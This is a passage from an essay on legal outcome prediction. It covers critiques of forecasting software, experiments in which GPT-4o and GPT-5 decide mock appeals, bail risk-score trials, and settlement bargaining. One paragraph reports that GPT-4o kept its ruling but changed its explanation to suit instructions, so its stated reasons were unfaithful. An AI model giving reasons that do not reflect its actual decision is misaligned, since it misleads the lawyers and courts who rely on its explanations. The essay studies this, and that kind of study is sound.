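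Pasquale and Cashwell conclude that prediction threatens the courts' legitimacy. They want any party who uses a prediction tool during litigation to tell the judge and the other side, and rules that give both sides access to the technology. Equal access is attractive, but the disclosure rule is harder to defend. American courts generally let lawyers keep their assessments of a case confidential. It would be odd to make the supplier's lawyer reveal the software's 60% estimate while letting the customer's lawyer keep a hunch of 70% secret.

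*Prediction, Pre-Emption, Presumption* (Kerr, 2013) focuses more on who receives the prediction. Holmes's forecasts served the person asking for advice. Kerr argues that machines increasingly make predictions about individuals for the benefit of institutions, which may use them to restrict people before they have done anything wrong. That danger mostly concerns risk scores, but an outcome prediction can serve either purpose. Holmes would have approved of the supplier's lawyer buying one to advise the supplier. An insurer that uses the same model to pick out which injured people will probably give up is much closer to what worries Kerr.

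### Why lawyers have to forecast anyway

Clients need forecasts, and lawyers have always made them. A supplier couldn't sensibly give customers credit if it had no idea whether courts would enforce its contracts. The critics accept this. McBride quotes Mireille Hildebrandt, whose work on law and computing underlies much of the COHUBICOL project, as writing that "we cannot act if we have no idea of the effects". Stiglitz counts Hart among the theorists who value law because it guides conduct, and law can guide people only if they know roughly what courts will do.

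Without software, lawyers would still forecast outcomes when advising clients, and they tend to be overconfident. Pasquale and Cashwell also can't object that a percentage is worse than no explanation, since a lawyer's "I'd say we have a decent chance" often comes with little more explanation.

But the reply shows only that lawyers must predict, not that legal judgement consists of prediction. Stiglitz proposes measuring how well law guides people by how well a model can predict rulings, but rulings can be highly predictable even when the text of the law gives a citizen little guidance. The model was most accurate for cases decided in June, when the Supreme Court issues many of its most controversial rulings, and got about 90% of them right. Stiglitz's explanation is that these cases tend to divide the justices along ideological lines.

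### When the odds and the legal answer differ

Some claims are worth making even though they are likely to lose. In the early 1950s Thurgood Marshall, who led the challenge to segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, doubted that a majority of the Supreme Court was ready to overturn *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 ruling that permitted segregation. Stiglitz thinks a model would probably have predicted a loss. The Court ruled unanimously for Marshall's side.

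Suppose a well-calibrated model had given Marshall a 10% chance of winning. That forecast would have had no bearing on his task, which was to show that segregation violated the Constitution. American procedural rules similarly allow a lawyer in federal court to make a claim that existing law doesn't support, as long as there is a serious argument for changing the law. The test is the quality of the argument, and there is no minimum chance of success. Marshall's clients would still have needed to know the odds, because they would bear the consequences of losing.

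A forecast can also be accurate because a judge is biased. Suppose a tenant has a 30% chance of winning before one judge and would have a 60% chance before any other judge in the building. If the difference comes from hostility to tenants, the accuracy of the 30% forecast is evidence of the judge's bias. The lawyer should tell the client about the forecast and consider whether there are grounds to ask for another judge or to prepare an appeal. The 30% figure alone would not reveal the bias, because a weak claim could have the same forecast. Comparing judges might reveal it, if they hear similar cases.

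Pasquale and Cashwell point out that an analyst who finds a judge biased against one kind of claim can publish the finding or sell the forecast to lawyers. Lawyers who buy the forecast may then stop bringing good claims of that kind. The judge would face fewer challenges, and the bias would do more harm than it did before anyone measured it.

In other cases the lawyer's legal advice is correct and the client will lose anyway. Suppose a statute plainly entitles a builder to $8,000, but the local judge always misreads it and an appeal would cost $15,000. The lawyer should tell the builder, "You are entitled to the money, but you almost certainly won't get it." This advice is clear, but it is hard to understand under Holmes's definition, which says the law is nothing more than what the court will do.

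If law were only a prediction of what courts will do, the highest court could not get the law wrong. Yet lawyers and dissenting judges often say that it has, and the court sometimes overrules an earlier decision because it now thinks the decision was wrong. A defender of Holmes could answer that "entitled" is also a forecast, of what an appeal court would do, but this does not explain mistakes by the highest court, because no appeal court sits above it.

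The distinction is also useful to the builder. If told only "you have a 5% chance", the builder may conclude that the claim was bad and stop relying on the statute, but might ask a trade association to pay for the appeal after also hearing an assessment of the claim's legal merits.

Legal judgement includes deciding which ruling the statutes, precedents and facts support, and a forecast doesn't answer that question. That doesn't mean only people can answer it. Pasquale and Cashwell could reasonably assume in 2018 that only people could, because the software they were criticising produced a yes or a no. But a language model can be given the whole case file and asked to write the ruling.

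### A language model decides a war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to repeat an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges heard a simulated appeal by a military commander convicted of helping an army that committed atrocities. The legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that the commander directed the help specifically at the crimes.

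Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a real precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that pointed to reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant, though persuasive rather than binding, while the defendant's later behaviour was not supposed to matter.

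Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations, using summaries of the longest documents because the full text was too long for the model. In a separate test, they asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. The table shows the share who upheld it, calculated from their reported results.

| Defendant and precedent | Judges | GPT-4o deciding | GPT-4o predicting judges |
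|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 40% | 100% | 72% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 96% | 72% |
| Sympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 88% | 72% | 68% |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported it and 76% when it didn't. The judges did the reverse, upholding it about 65% of the time when the precedent supported it and 86% when it didn't. GPT-4o therefore followed precedent more closely than the judges, but far from strictly, since it still upheld the conviction in most runs where the precedent went against it. There were only 31 judges in four groups, so some of their odd pattern may be due to chance.

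The last column is the most relevant to the difference between judging and forecasting. GPT-4o was better in this case at applying the law than at predicting how judges would apply it. When Posner and Saran asked it to decide, the precedent changed its answers. When they asked it to predict judges' decisions, it gave nearly the same number every time and missed the large effect of sympathy when the precedent supported conviction. They suggest that it may have relied on the base rate, which is that most appeals fail.

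The model is now old, but Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with several newer models and different settings. In 12 of 14 repeats, the results were closer to the law students' than to the judges'. The students had also taken the test and largely followed precedent. Some models that could read the full documents did respond to sympathy, though not consistently.

### A car accident in Kansas

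American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals. In a second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 an ordinary problem that Klerman and Spamann had set for 61 federal judges. A passenger was injured in a car crash, and the court valued the pain and other non-financial harm at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

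In half the scenarios, the judge sat in Wyoming, which had a simple rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, the judge sat in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also swapped the accident state with the parties' home state and varied which party deserved more sympathy, for eight scenarios in total.

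GPT-5 gave the answer the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while two older models scored 50%. Neither the models nor the judges responded to sympathy.

The judges did better than 52% when the law was clear. If the four Wyoming scenarios count equally, they followed the rule about 77% of the time there, compared with 45% in South Dakota. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. It lists several considerations, including where the injury happened, and case law lets judges weigh them differently. One judge applied Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and scoring that as an error seems harsh. GPT-5's 100% in South Dakota therefore measures its agreement with the experimenters,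 which isn't quite the same as legal correctness.

### Do machines only predict?

These results show that GPT-5 can't have been merely forecasting the judges, because its answers would have matched a judge's only about half the time. Language models do learn by predicting text, but predicting the next word of a sound legal opinion is different from predicting what a court will do.

McBride makes a deeper objection, that text resembling legal reasoning is no evidence of legal reasoning. The software finds statistical patterns in its training data and at no point reflects on what justice requires. McBride was writing about models of GPT-4's generation. A well-written opinion proves little by itself, but experiments like these also test whether the answer changes when it should, by changing one fact at a time.

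GPT-4.1, one of the older models, scored 100% in South Dakota and 0% in Wyoming, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived, which happened to match South Dakota's law. GPT-5 changed its answer when the rule changed and ignored which party was sympathetic, as a careful lawyer would. Hart would still ask whether GPT-5 accepts the rule as a reason, which can't be determined from a record of its answers.

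In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, Kerr and Mathen (2014) imagine that surgeons operate on the Chief Justice of the United States and discover that he is a machine. He had graduated from Harvard Law School and written landmark rulings without anyone noticing. The arguments in those rulings would read exactly as before. Kerr and Mathen nevertheless doubt that a machine could justify a ruling, because they regard justification as a moral act by a member of the community that has to live under the ruling.

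This objection is much stronger against a machine judge than against a machine adviser. The supplier needs a correct legal answer and someone able to check it. Its lawyer's research tool doesn't have to belong to the community, just as a textbook doesn't have to.

### What giving reasons does

An official in Wisconsin once defended secret sentencing algorithms by saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too". Pasquale and Cashwell answer that judges have to explain their important decisions. American government agencies have a similar duty when they make rules. The losing side can challenge a judge's explanation. The explanation also commits the judge in later cases, which an estimate that one side has a 60% chance of winning does not do. If a judge rules that a customer who says nothing for 30 days has accepted the goods, the judge must apply the same rule to a more likeable customer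 next month or explain why that case is different.

Legal realists have long replied that judges often decide on grounds other than the law and use their stated reasons to hide this. *Judge AI* supports them to some extent. The defendant's character seems to have influenced the judges' votes, but none mentioned sympathy. Three of the 31 judges wrote explanations that supported the opposite of their own ruling, though they had only an hour to work. GPT-4o's explanations never contradicted its rulings.

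The model's reasons aren't fully trustworthy either. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist would. It upheld the conviction every time, as before, but changed its explanation to suit the instructions, now citing the realities of modern warfare. A lawyer who asks a language model to explain its advice should therefore check whether the reasons support the advice, instead of assuming that they produced it. Appeal courts already treat trial judges this way, checking whether the reasons hold up without being able to see what led the judge to the decision.

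### Is following the rules better judging?

Posner and Saran deny that GPT-4o was the better judge in the war crimes appeal. They argue that it decided much as the law students did, so anyone who prefers it must also think that students are better judges than professionals. This doesn't follow, because students could be better at ignoring a defendant's charm and worse at nearly everything else a judge does. No judge was willing to say that remorse after the war was a good reason to acquit, which is strange if it was one.

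Their other argument is more persuasive. Rules sometimes produce unjust results, and judges can prevent this by bending them. In the car accident study, the judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. Many of the judges may have thought it wrong to take $500,000 from a badly injured woman. They took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as a violation of the right to a jury trial. A judge as strict as GPT-5 would have kept applying the cap until that ruling.

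But some judges departed from the rule only because they got confused about which state the passenger lived in. A fair way to tell a just departure from a mistake is to ask whether the judge could defend it in the written ruling. In South Dakota, a judge could argue openly that the facts pointed to the state with no cap. Wyoming's rule left no room for that argument, so a judge who disliked the cap could only misapply the rule or criticise it while following it. GPT-5's consistency is an advantage in Wyoming, but in South Dakota it might mean that the model misses the purpose of the flexibility.

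The supplier's lawyer needs separate answers to "who should win?" and "who will win?" If a language model rules for the supplier in all 25 runs, the supplier could still lose, because the runs repeat one model's reading of the law, and the judge may read it differently or disbelieve a witness. If the docket model puts the chance of winning at 60%, the lawyer should try to find out why a claim that looks so strong in law loses so often in court.

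## What happens when judges are given a score

A lawyer who asks why a strong claim has only a 60% chance of winning is treating the forecast as data. Critics doubt that many people do this, even when the rules leave the decision to a person. Bail courts are a good place to test their doubt, because researchers can show a judge a risk score in some cases, withhold it in others and compare the results.

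Courts describe these scores much as vendors describe outcome predictions. When judges in Polk County, Iowa, began using one, the state's court system announced that the score was a resource for the judge, who would always make the final decision.

### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists describe two opposite mistakes that people make with a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A judge with this bias would demand cash bail from someone with a high score even after learning that a clerk had mistakenly recorded the missed court dates behind it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give the advice less weight than the machine's track record justifies, often after seeing the machine fail. A judge with this aversion would glance at the score and make the same decision they would have made without it.

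If automation bias is common, judges' decisions should move sharply toward the recommendations once judges can see them, even when those are wrong. If aversion is common, decisions should hardly change, and any early effect should fade as judges see people with low scores miss court.

A judge and a formula that both use the same criminal record will often reach the same answer independently, so the rate of agreement doesn't show whether the score influenced the judge. To measure influence, researchers need to know how often judges would have agreed with the score without seeing it.

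### The trial in Dane County

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured what happens when judges are given scores from the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to rate a person's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return and pays nothing.

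*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, and in odd-numbered cases the judge decided without it. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from the lawyers. Prosecutors couldn't influence the numbering, so any difference between the groups should come from the score or from chance.

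*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had the score, and in 69.9% when the judge never saw the recommendation. The score therefore brought a net of about one more decision in eighteen into line with the recommendation.

In their review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the 70% figure as the rate at which judges followed the score after seeing it, but in the published counts it is the rate for the group without the score.

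The changes also went in both directions, as the counts show:

| What the score recommended | Cash bail when the judge had no score | Cash bail when the judge had the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

When given the score, the judge became harsher toward people the formula rated as risky and slightly more lenient toward the rest. The two changes cancelled out, so anyone looking only at the last row would conclude that the score had no effect.

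The Associated Press (2019) reported on a Dane County hearing for a man accused of punching a woman and taking her phone when she called the police. He had also missed a court date. The court official called it "a close call", ordered a signature bond and said the decision would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". A score that has a small effect on average can still determine the outcome when the other evidence is evenly balanced, as in this case.

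The trial ran until the end of 2019, and the score's influence on decisions was clearer in the full data. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that decisions moved toward the recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. Most of that difference came from more people having to post bail of $500 or less.

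### Whether the decisions improved

A score's influence on judges would be welcome if it led to better decisions. A judge at a bail hearing can err by releasing someone without bail who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have done neither without it. Researchers can't observe the second kind of error directly, since it depends on what the person would have done without bail.

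Random assignment solves part of this problem. In a hypothetical example, 70 of every 100 defendants in each group would behave if released without bail. The judge releases 60 of those 70 without bail when there is no score and 57 when there is one, so needless bail rises from 10 cases to 13. The researchers can count the 60 and the 57 but not the 70, the 10 or the 13. Because random assignment made the two groups alike, 3 fewer correct releases must mean 3 more cases of needless bail.

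Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score did not significantly change either kind of error, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They also compared the judge alone with a court that automatically follows every recommendation. The county never tried this, so they could only calculate a range for the difference. Following the score automatically would have caused more needless bail, since the score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge without it imposed cash bail in 25%. The number of people wrongly released generally would not have differed significantly. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

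Which policy is better depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a wrong release. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. If someone thinks failing to prevent a violent crime is ten times as bad as demanding bail needlessly, their ratio is 0.1, and the data don't favour either policy.

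This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges made predictions worse when they overrode the algorithm. That study compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, while the Dane County comparison also depends on how severe the county made its recommendations. The county could have been more lenient with the same scores by recommending cash bail only at higher ratings.

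The changed decisions did not affect what defendants did, either. Over the whole trial, 28% of people in cases with the score and 27% in cases without it committed a new crime. Griffin, Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in this county. The other is that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the second is right, a judge who blindly followed every recommendation would have produced much the same crime rate, so we can learn almost nothing from the crime figures about how much the judge relied on the score.

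### Averages that hide changes

The score may also have affected men and women differently. In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, 21% of women had to pay cash bail when judges weren't given the score, and 16% when they were. For men, the shares were 26% and 28%. Imai and colleagues call such evidence suggestive at most, and differences this small could be due to chance. But a score could widen a gap between groups in this way without changing the average.

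Polk County, Iowa, began a second trial of the same score in January 2018. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results, which Danser and colleagues reported in a working paper. Judges who had the score were more likely to require no payment, but also more likely to require high bail. Reoffending didn't change. There were signs that more people missed court, though the researchers had several competing explanations for this.

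Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison, but left the sentence to the judge. The scores changed how judges treated defendants rated low risk relative to those rated high risk, but the overall imprisonment rate didn't fall. Judges were more lenient than the tool recommended toward young defendants and less lenient toward black defendants. They also used the scores less over time.

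Being young usually raises a defendant's risk score, but many judges consider it a reason for mercy. A judge can accept that a young defendant is more likely to reoffend and still choose a shorter sentence, just as a client can accept a 60% chance of winning and still settle. Leniency toward the young therefore isn't necessarily algorithm aversion. The harsher treatment of black defendants is much harder to defend this way.

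### When a score comes with a new rule

The clearest sign that scores can strongly influence judges comes from Travis County, Texas. In January 2013 the county went from using no risk scores to scoring 75% of defendants. Sloan and colleagues compared people arrested just before the change with people arrested just after it, who should have been otherwise similar. After the change, judges released more people without requiring payment and detained fewer, and racial gaps didn't widen.

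But the county had said it wanted this, so the judges may have been responding to the new policy as much as to the scores, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two. The problem is worse in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2014 together with other reforms. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more people without a rise in missed court dates or new charges. The county had already been using a different risk score, so having a score can't explain the change.

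A 2011 Kentucky law made release without payment the default for people whom a risk assessment tool rated low or moderate risk. Judges were expected to give a reason for departing from this default. In a 2019 paper on Kentucky bail decisions, Alex Albright cautions that the final outcome need not follow the tool's prediction, because judges still have discretion.

Requiring judges to explain departures from a score could have a large effect on their decisions even if the score is worthless. A judge who mildly disagrees with the score has to do extra work to depart from it, and takes more of the blame if the departure goes wrong. Researchers could test this by giving some judges only a score, and others the same score with a duty to explain departures. If departures fell from 30% of cases to 25% in the first group and to 10% in the second, the duty to explain would account for most of the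 second group's drop.

Combining many studies doesn't remove this problem. In 2019, Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies of risk scores, covering more than 1.4 million people. The scores were associated with lower rates of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). At that ratio, a court that had been jailing 40 of every 100 people would jail about 30, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. But about half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, often because the score was introduced alongside other reforms, and no significant effect remained once the researchers excluded those studies. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence that the scores have any effect on incarceration.

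### Has anyone ruled out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence doesn't show judges relying on them too much. They think the declining use of the scores in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias.

They have good grounds for calling the effects modest. Besides the field studies, they cite an experiment in which people shown an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Nielsen and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the practitioners who were required to use such tools used them only as a formality, often making decisions that didn't match the score.

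Their reassurance about automation bias is less convincing, because even if a score changes few decisions, those changes could all be mistakes. In Dane County, the score changed roughly 53 of the 948 decisions made with it. These could all have been close calls where the score was a sensible tie-breaker, or cases where the judge ignored better evidence. The trial found no significant change in errors, which is consistent with a mixture of the two, but it could easily have missed a small change in either direction.

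To test for automation bias directly, researchers could give judges some scores known to be wrong and count how often the judges notice. They couldn't do this with real defendants, but mock cases would work. Until someone runs such a test on judges, it is fairest to treat automation bias in bail courts as unproven.

### How a trial's design affects the result

Trials may also underestimate how much judges would rely on a score in ordinary use. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a single judge decided both the cases with the score and those without it in the Dane County data. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently may ignore a score that is available only half the time. The judge might also learn which facts raise the score and give them more weight in every case. Either habit would make decisions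 in the two groups look alike.

Raji and Liu model the first habit by assuming that a judge becomes more responsive the more often the score appears:

chance of following the score when the judge would otherwise disagree = b + a × share of cases with a score

Here b is the judge's starting willingness to follow the score, and a is how much that willingness rises when the judge sees a score in every case. If b is 20% and a is 40%, a judge who sees the score in half of all cases follows it in 40% of the cases where the two disagree. With a score in every case, the same judge would follow it in 60%, so a county that relied on the trial would underestimate how often its judges follow the score.

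A trial can also overstate the score's influence, because judges may respond less to each warning when every case has a score. Limited jail space, for example, may mean a judge can act on only so many warnings. A judge who sees many wrong predictions may also lose trust in them, so a trial of a poor score is weak evidence of how judges would respond to a better one.

Raji and Liu applied these assumptions to the Dane County data and simulated trials with different designs. Changing how often each judge saw the score altered the measured effect by up to ten times for nonwhite women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation assumes that judges behave this way, so it doesn't show that the real trial was wrong. Imai and colleagues had checked whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign of it. But their check only changed the order of the cases. The judge would still have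 seen the score in half of them, so the check couldn't detect a habit that depends on how often the judge sees the score.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer trial in which judges worked in conditions closer to those of a lawyer at a desk. Judges in four Utah counties made their first decision about release online, without a hearing. They had the charges, a police officer's account, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in randomly chosen cases, the score. A judge who never meets the defendant has fewer impressions to weigh against the score, so the score might have more influence.

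### From judges to lawyers

Nielsen and colleagues identify AI in private practice as a gap in the research and warn that evidence from criminal courts may be a poor guide to it. Governments usually adopt risk scores to make decisions more uniform, accurate and fair, while private lawyers care more about efficiency and results. Their experiment gave 206 law students AI highlighting, one-sentence summaries, both or neither while they worked on legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Highlighting alone made the students about 30% faster with no measured loss of quality, and summaries alone made no difference. But the students received no estimate of the chance of winning, so the experiment can't show how such an estimate would affect their advice.

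Some differences suggest that lawyers would rely on a forecast more than judges rely on a risk score. The Public Safety Assessment is coarse. It gives ratings from 1 to 6, which a chart converts into a colour-coded recommendation from green to red (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022). A judge who has seen thousands of defendants may reasonably think that a 4 adds little. An outcome prediction of 60%, presented with the judge's record and a list of similar cases, looks much more specific to the supplier's dispute. The detail could also help the supplier's lawyer find mistakes, but only if the lawyer reads the similar cases.

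Lawyers also get less feedback than judges. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) describes extended data from Dane County in which 968 of 4,445 arrestees had at least two cases, so the court saw many people again and could learn that a low score had been wrong. Judges in Virginia used their scores less over time, but lawyers might not lose trust in a forecast, because most lawsuits settle and they rarely see it fail.

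Counties gave judges the scores whether or not the judges wanted them, while many law firms choose to buy their prediction software. People are probably less suspicious of a forecast they have paid for.

The supplier's lawyer does have the advantage of much more time than a bail judge, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. But this advantage shrinks in a practice that handles hundreds of small claims, where a lawyer may spend no longer on an offer than a judge spends on a defendant.

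Judges and lawyers also answer to different people. A judge owes a duty to the public and has to consider the defendant's liberty as well as the risk of crime. A lawyer serves one client, who may also have seen the forecast. If the lawyer recommends refusing the $250,000 against the software's advice and the supplier loses, the lawyer will have to explain the recommendation, whereas a lawyer who followed the software can cite the forecast. No law requires this explanation, but having to give it could discourage departures in the same way as Kentucky's rule. A firm that required written reasons only for disagreeing with the software would strengthen the effect.

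A firm could measure how much forecasts influence its lawyers' advice by copying the Dane County design. Lawyers would see the forecast before writing their advice in even-numbered files and after writing it in odd-numbered ones, so every client would still get the benefit of it. If the advice matched the software in 80% of the even files and 65% of the odd ones, the forecast would be changing about 15 pieces of advice in every hundred. The firm would need many files, though. The margin of uncertainty was about 2 percentage points with Dane County's 1,891 cases and would be about 6 with 200 files, which is enough to detect a 15-point influence but not one as small as that found in Dane County.

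## How predictions change settlements and the choice of cases

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, so the software's 60% is more likely to affect the supplier's negotiations than a trial. It can do so even if the supplier's lawyer ignores it, because the customer may have the same figure. The supplier may also have asked a chatbot for another figure, and a law firm may use a forecast to decide whether to take the claim.

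### Why disputes fail to settle

A trial costs both sides money, so there is usually some payment that both would prefer to a trial. In Priest and Klein's account, settlement talks fail when the two sides disagree too much about the odds of winning. This happens mostly in close cases, where small errors in judging the case can leave each side expecting to win. Such errors hardly matter in a one-sided case, because both sides still expect the same winner.

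Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, gives the condition for a settlement when both sides are optimistic and each pays its own costs:

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × award ≤ the two sides' trial costs added together

Suppose a supplier sues a customer for $500,000, and a trial would cost each of them $50,000. The supplier puts its chance of winning at 75%, while the customer puts the supplier's chance at 45%. That gap of 30 percentage points is worth $150,000, which is more than the $100,000 they would save between them by settling. The supplier won't take less than $325,000, and the customer won't pay more than $275,000.

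*Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997) reports earlier experiments in which each side's bias toward its own case caused talks to fail. Lera and colleagues found that very uncertain lawsuits settle less often than moderately uncertain ones, which also fits Priest and Klein's account.

Stiglitz tested whether the Supreme Court's cases in the 2024 term were mostly close, as the account implies. The model's forecasts clustered a little above a 50% chance of reversal, and few appeals looked certain to fail. This supports the account only weakly, because the justices choose their own cases and a model with limited information would also give many forecasts near 50%.

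### A forecast that both sides see

If the supplier and the customer both accept the 60% forecast, the supplier will take anything above $250,000 and the customer will pay up to $350,000. They can now settle, perhaps for $300,000. Stiglitz cites an experiment in Chen and Niblett's *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (2025) as evidence that forecasts of legal outcomes bring the two sides' beliefs closer together.

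But both sides settle because they believe the forecast, whether or not it is accurate. If the supplier's true chance of winning were 40%, a settlement based on that figure would be about $200,000, so the customer would overpay by $100,000, and the settlement would hide the error.

### A forecast that one side keeps

Suppose instead that only the customer has the 60% forecast, and the supplier puts its own chance of winning at 45%. The supplier would then accept any offer above $175,000. The customer can offer $200,000 without revealing the forecast and settle for $100,000 less than if both had seen it. In *Game Over*, Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI to make agreements quick and predictable, but also expects sophisticated negotiators to use what the other side doesn't know to move the bargaining range in their favour.

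Gans shows why a party might fail to keep its forecast secret. In the model, the forecast is never wrong and each side knows whether the other has bought one. A customer would show the supplier a favourable forecast, so the supplier can treat silence as a sign that the forecast was bad, which means one purchase informs both sides.

Real forecasts are much less certain, and a law firm that never shares its forecasts reveals nothing by withholding one. The supplier's best protection is to get its own forecast, though an individual with a single claim may not be able to afford one. Gans also finds that two sides who already agree about the odds would settle before paying for a forecast, which suggests that vendors should sell subscriptions instead of single forecasts, as most already do.

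### The trial in Mexico City's labour court

Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tested forecasts in real lawsuits. Mexico City's labour court receives more than 35,000 cases a year, nearly all from dismissed workers who say their employers owe them severance pay. The researchers trained a model on past cases. At randomly chosen hearings, they gave a printed forecast for that case to whoever attended and spent about five minutes explaining it.

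The parties needed the information. In the first phase, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, and employers' lawyers put their side's chance at 68%. These add up to 147%, when they should add up to 100%. The model estimated the workers' chance at 41%.

Without a forecast, 6% of cases settled on the day of the hearing. The forecast raised this rate by about 5 percentage points. In a second phase, limited to first hearings, it raised the rate from 16% to about 20%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

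The whole effect came from the 18% of hearings that the worker attended. In those cases, the forecast raised the same-day settlement rate by about 13 percentage points, and most of the difference remained three and a half years later. When only the worker's lawyer attended, the forecast had no effect, that day or later. Sadka and colleagues conclude that the lawyers didn't pass it on. Workers who attend might be more willing to settle anyway, but the result held when the researchers accounted for this using hearing times, which affect attendance and are assigned at random by the court.

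The forecast worked only for workers with private lawyers. These lawyers typically charged about $100 to file a case and took 30% of any money recovered. The filing fee was high for the work involved, so a lawyer could profit from a claim that was bad for the client. After fees, about 40% of past cases filed by private lawyers left the worker worse off than not suing.

In Mexico City, more cases settled when clients received the predictions, but not when only their lawyers did. This complicates the claim that a prediction is only data for the lawyer to weigh. A client who wants to benefit from a forecast should ask to see it, because the lawyer may have a financial reason to withhold it.

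### The pull of the first number

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates closer to a number seen beforehand, even when that number carries little information. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

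An outcome prediction carries more information than the spin of a wheel, so a negotiator should move somewhat toward it. If a lawyer who thought the chance was 40% sees the 60% forecast and has good reason to give both estimates equal weight, 50% is a sensible new estimate, while 58% is a sign of anchoring.

In Mexico City, 29% of the settlements reached after a forecast were within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% of those reached without one, so negotiators didn't simply copy the forecast. The small difference may partly reflect useful information in the forecast rather than copying.

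The choice of which number to show probably matters more. In the second phase of the trial, workers saw what similar cases had settled for and the share of workers without a settlement who collected nothing. Employers saw the average amount that winning workers collected. All these figures came from the same records, and the court's mediators had suggested showing each side what it risked by refusing to settle.

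Predict.Law, a commercial product, values the claim of its invented crash victim at $133,000, assuming a win. If the chance of winning is 60%, the claim is worth about $80,000 before costs. A client who saw the larger figure first may turn down a good offer of $90,000 because it looks like a loss of $43,000.

### An insurer's authorised range

An insurer can use a software estimate to limit what its employees may offer. Suppose the software values an injury claim at $70,000 to $90,000, and the employee handling the claim may settle within that range but needs a supervisor's approval to go higher. The injured person's lawyer could convince this employee that the claim is worth $120,000 and still be offered $90,000, because the limit applies whatever the employee thinks the claim is worth.

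The best-known program of this kind is Colossus, which American insurers have used for decades to value injury claims. An employee enters details of the injuries and treatment, and Colossus returns a settlement range. In 2010 the insurer Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to end an examination by state regulators, who had found that it didn't adjust Colossus consistently from region to region. Allstate could therefore offer two people with the same injury different amounts because of a setting neither could see. Colossus estimates the value of a claim and doesn't forecast a ruling, but an insurer could use an outcome prediction to set a range in the same way.

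### Clients who arrive with a number

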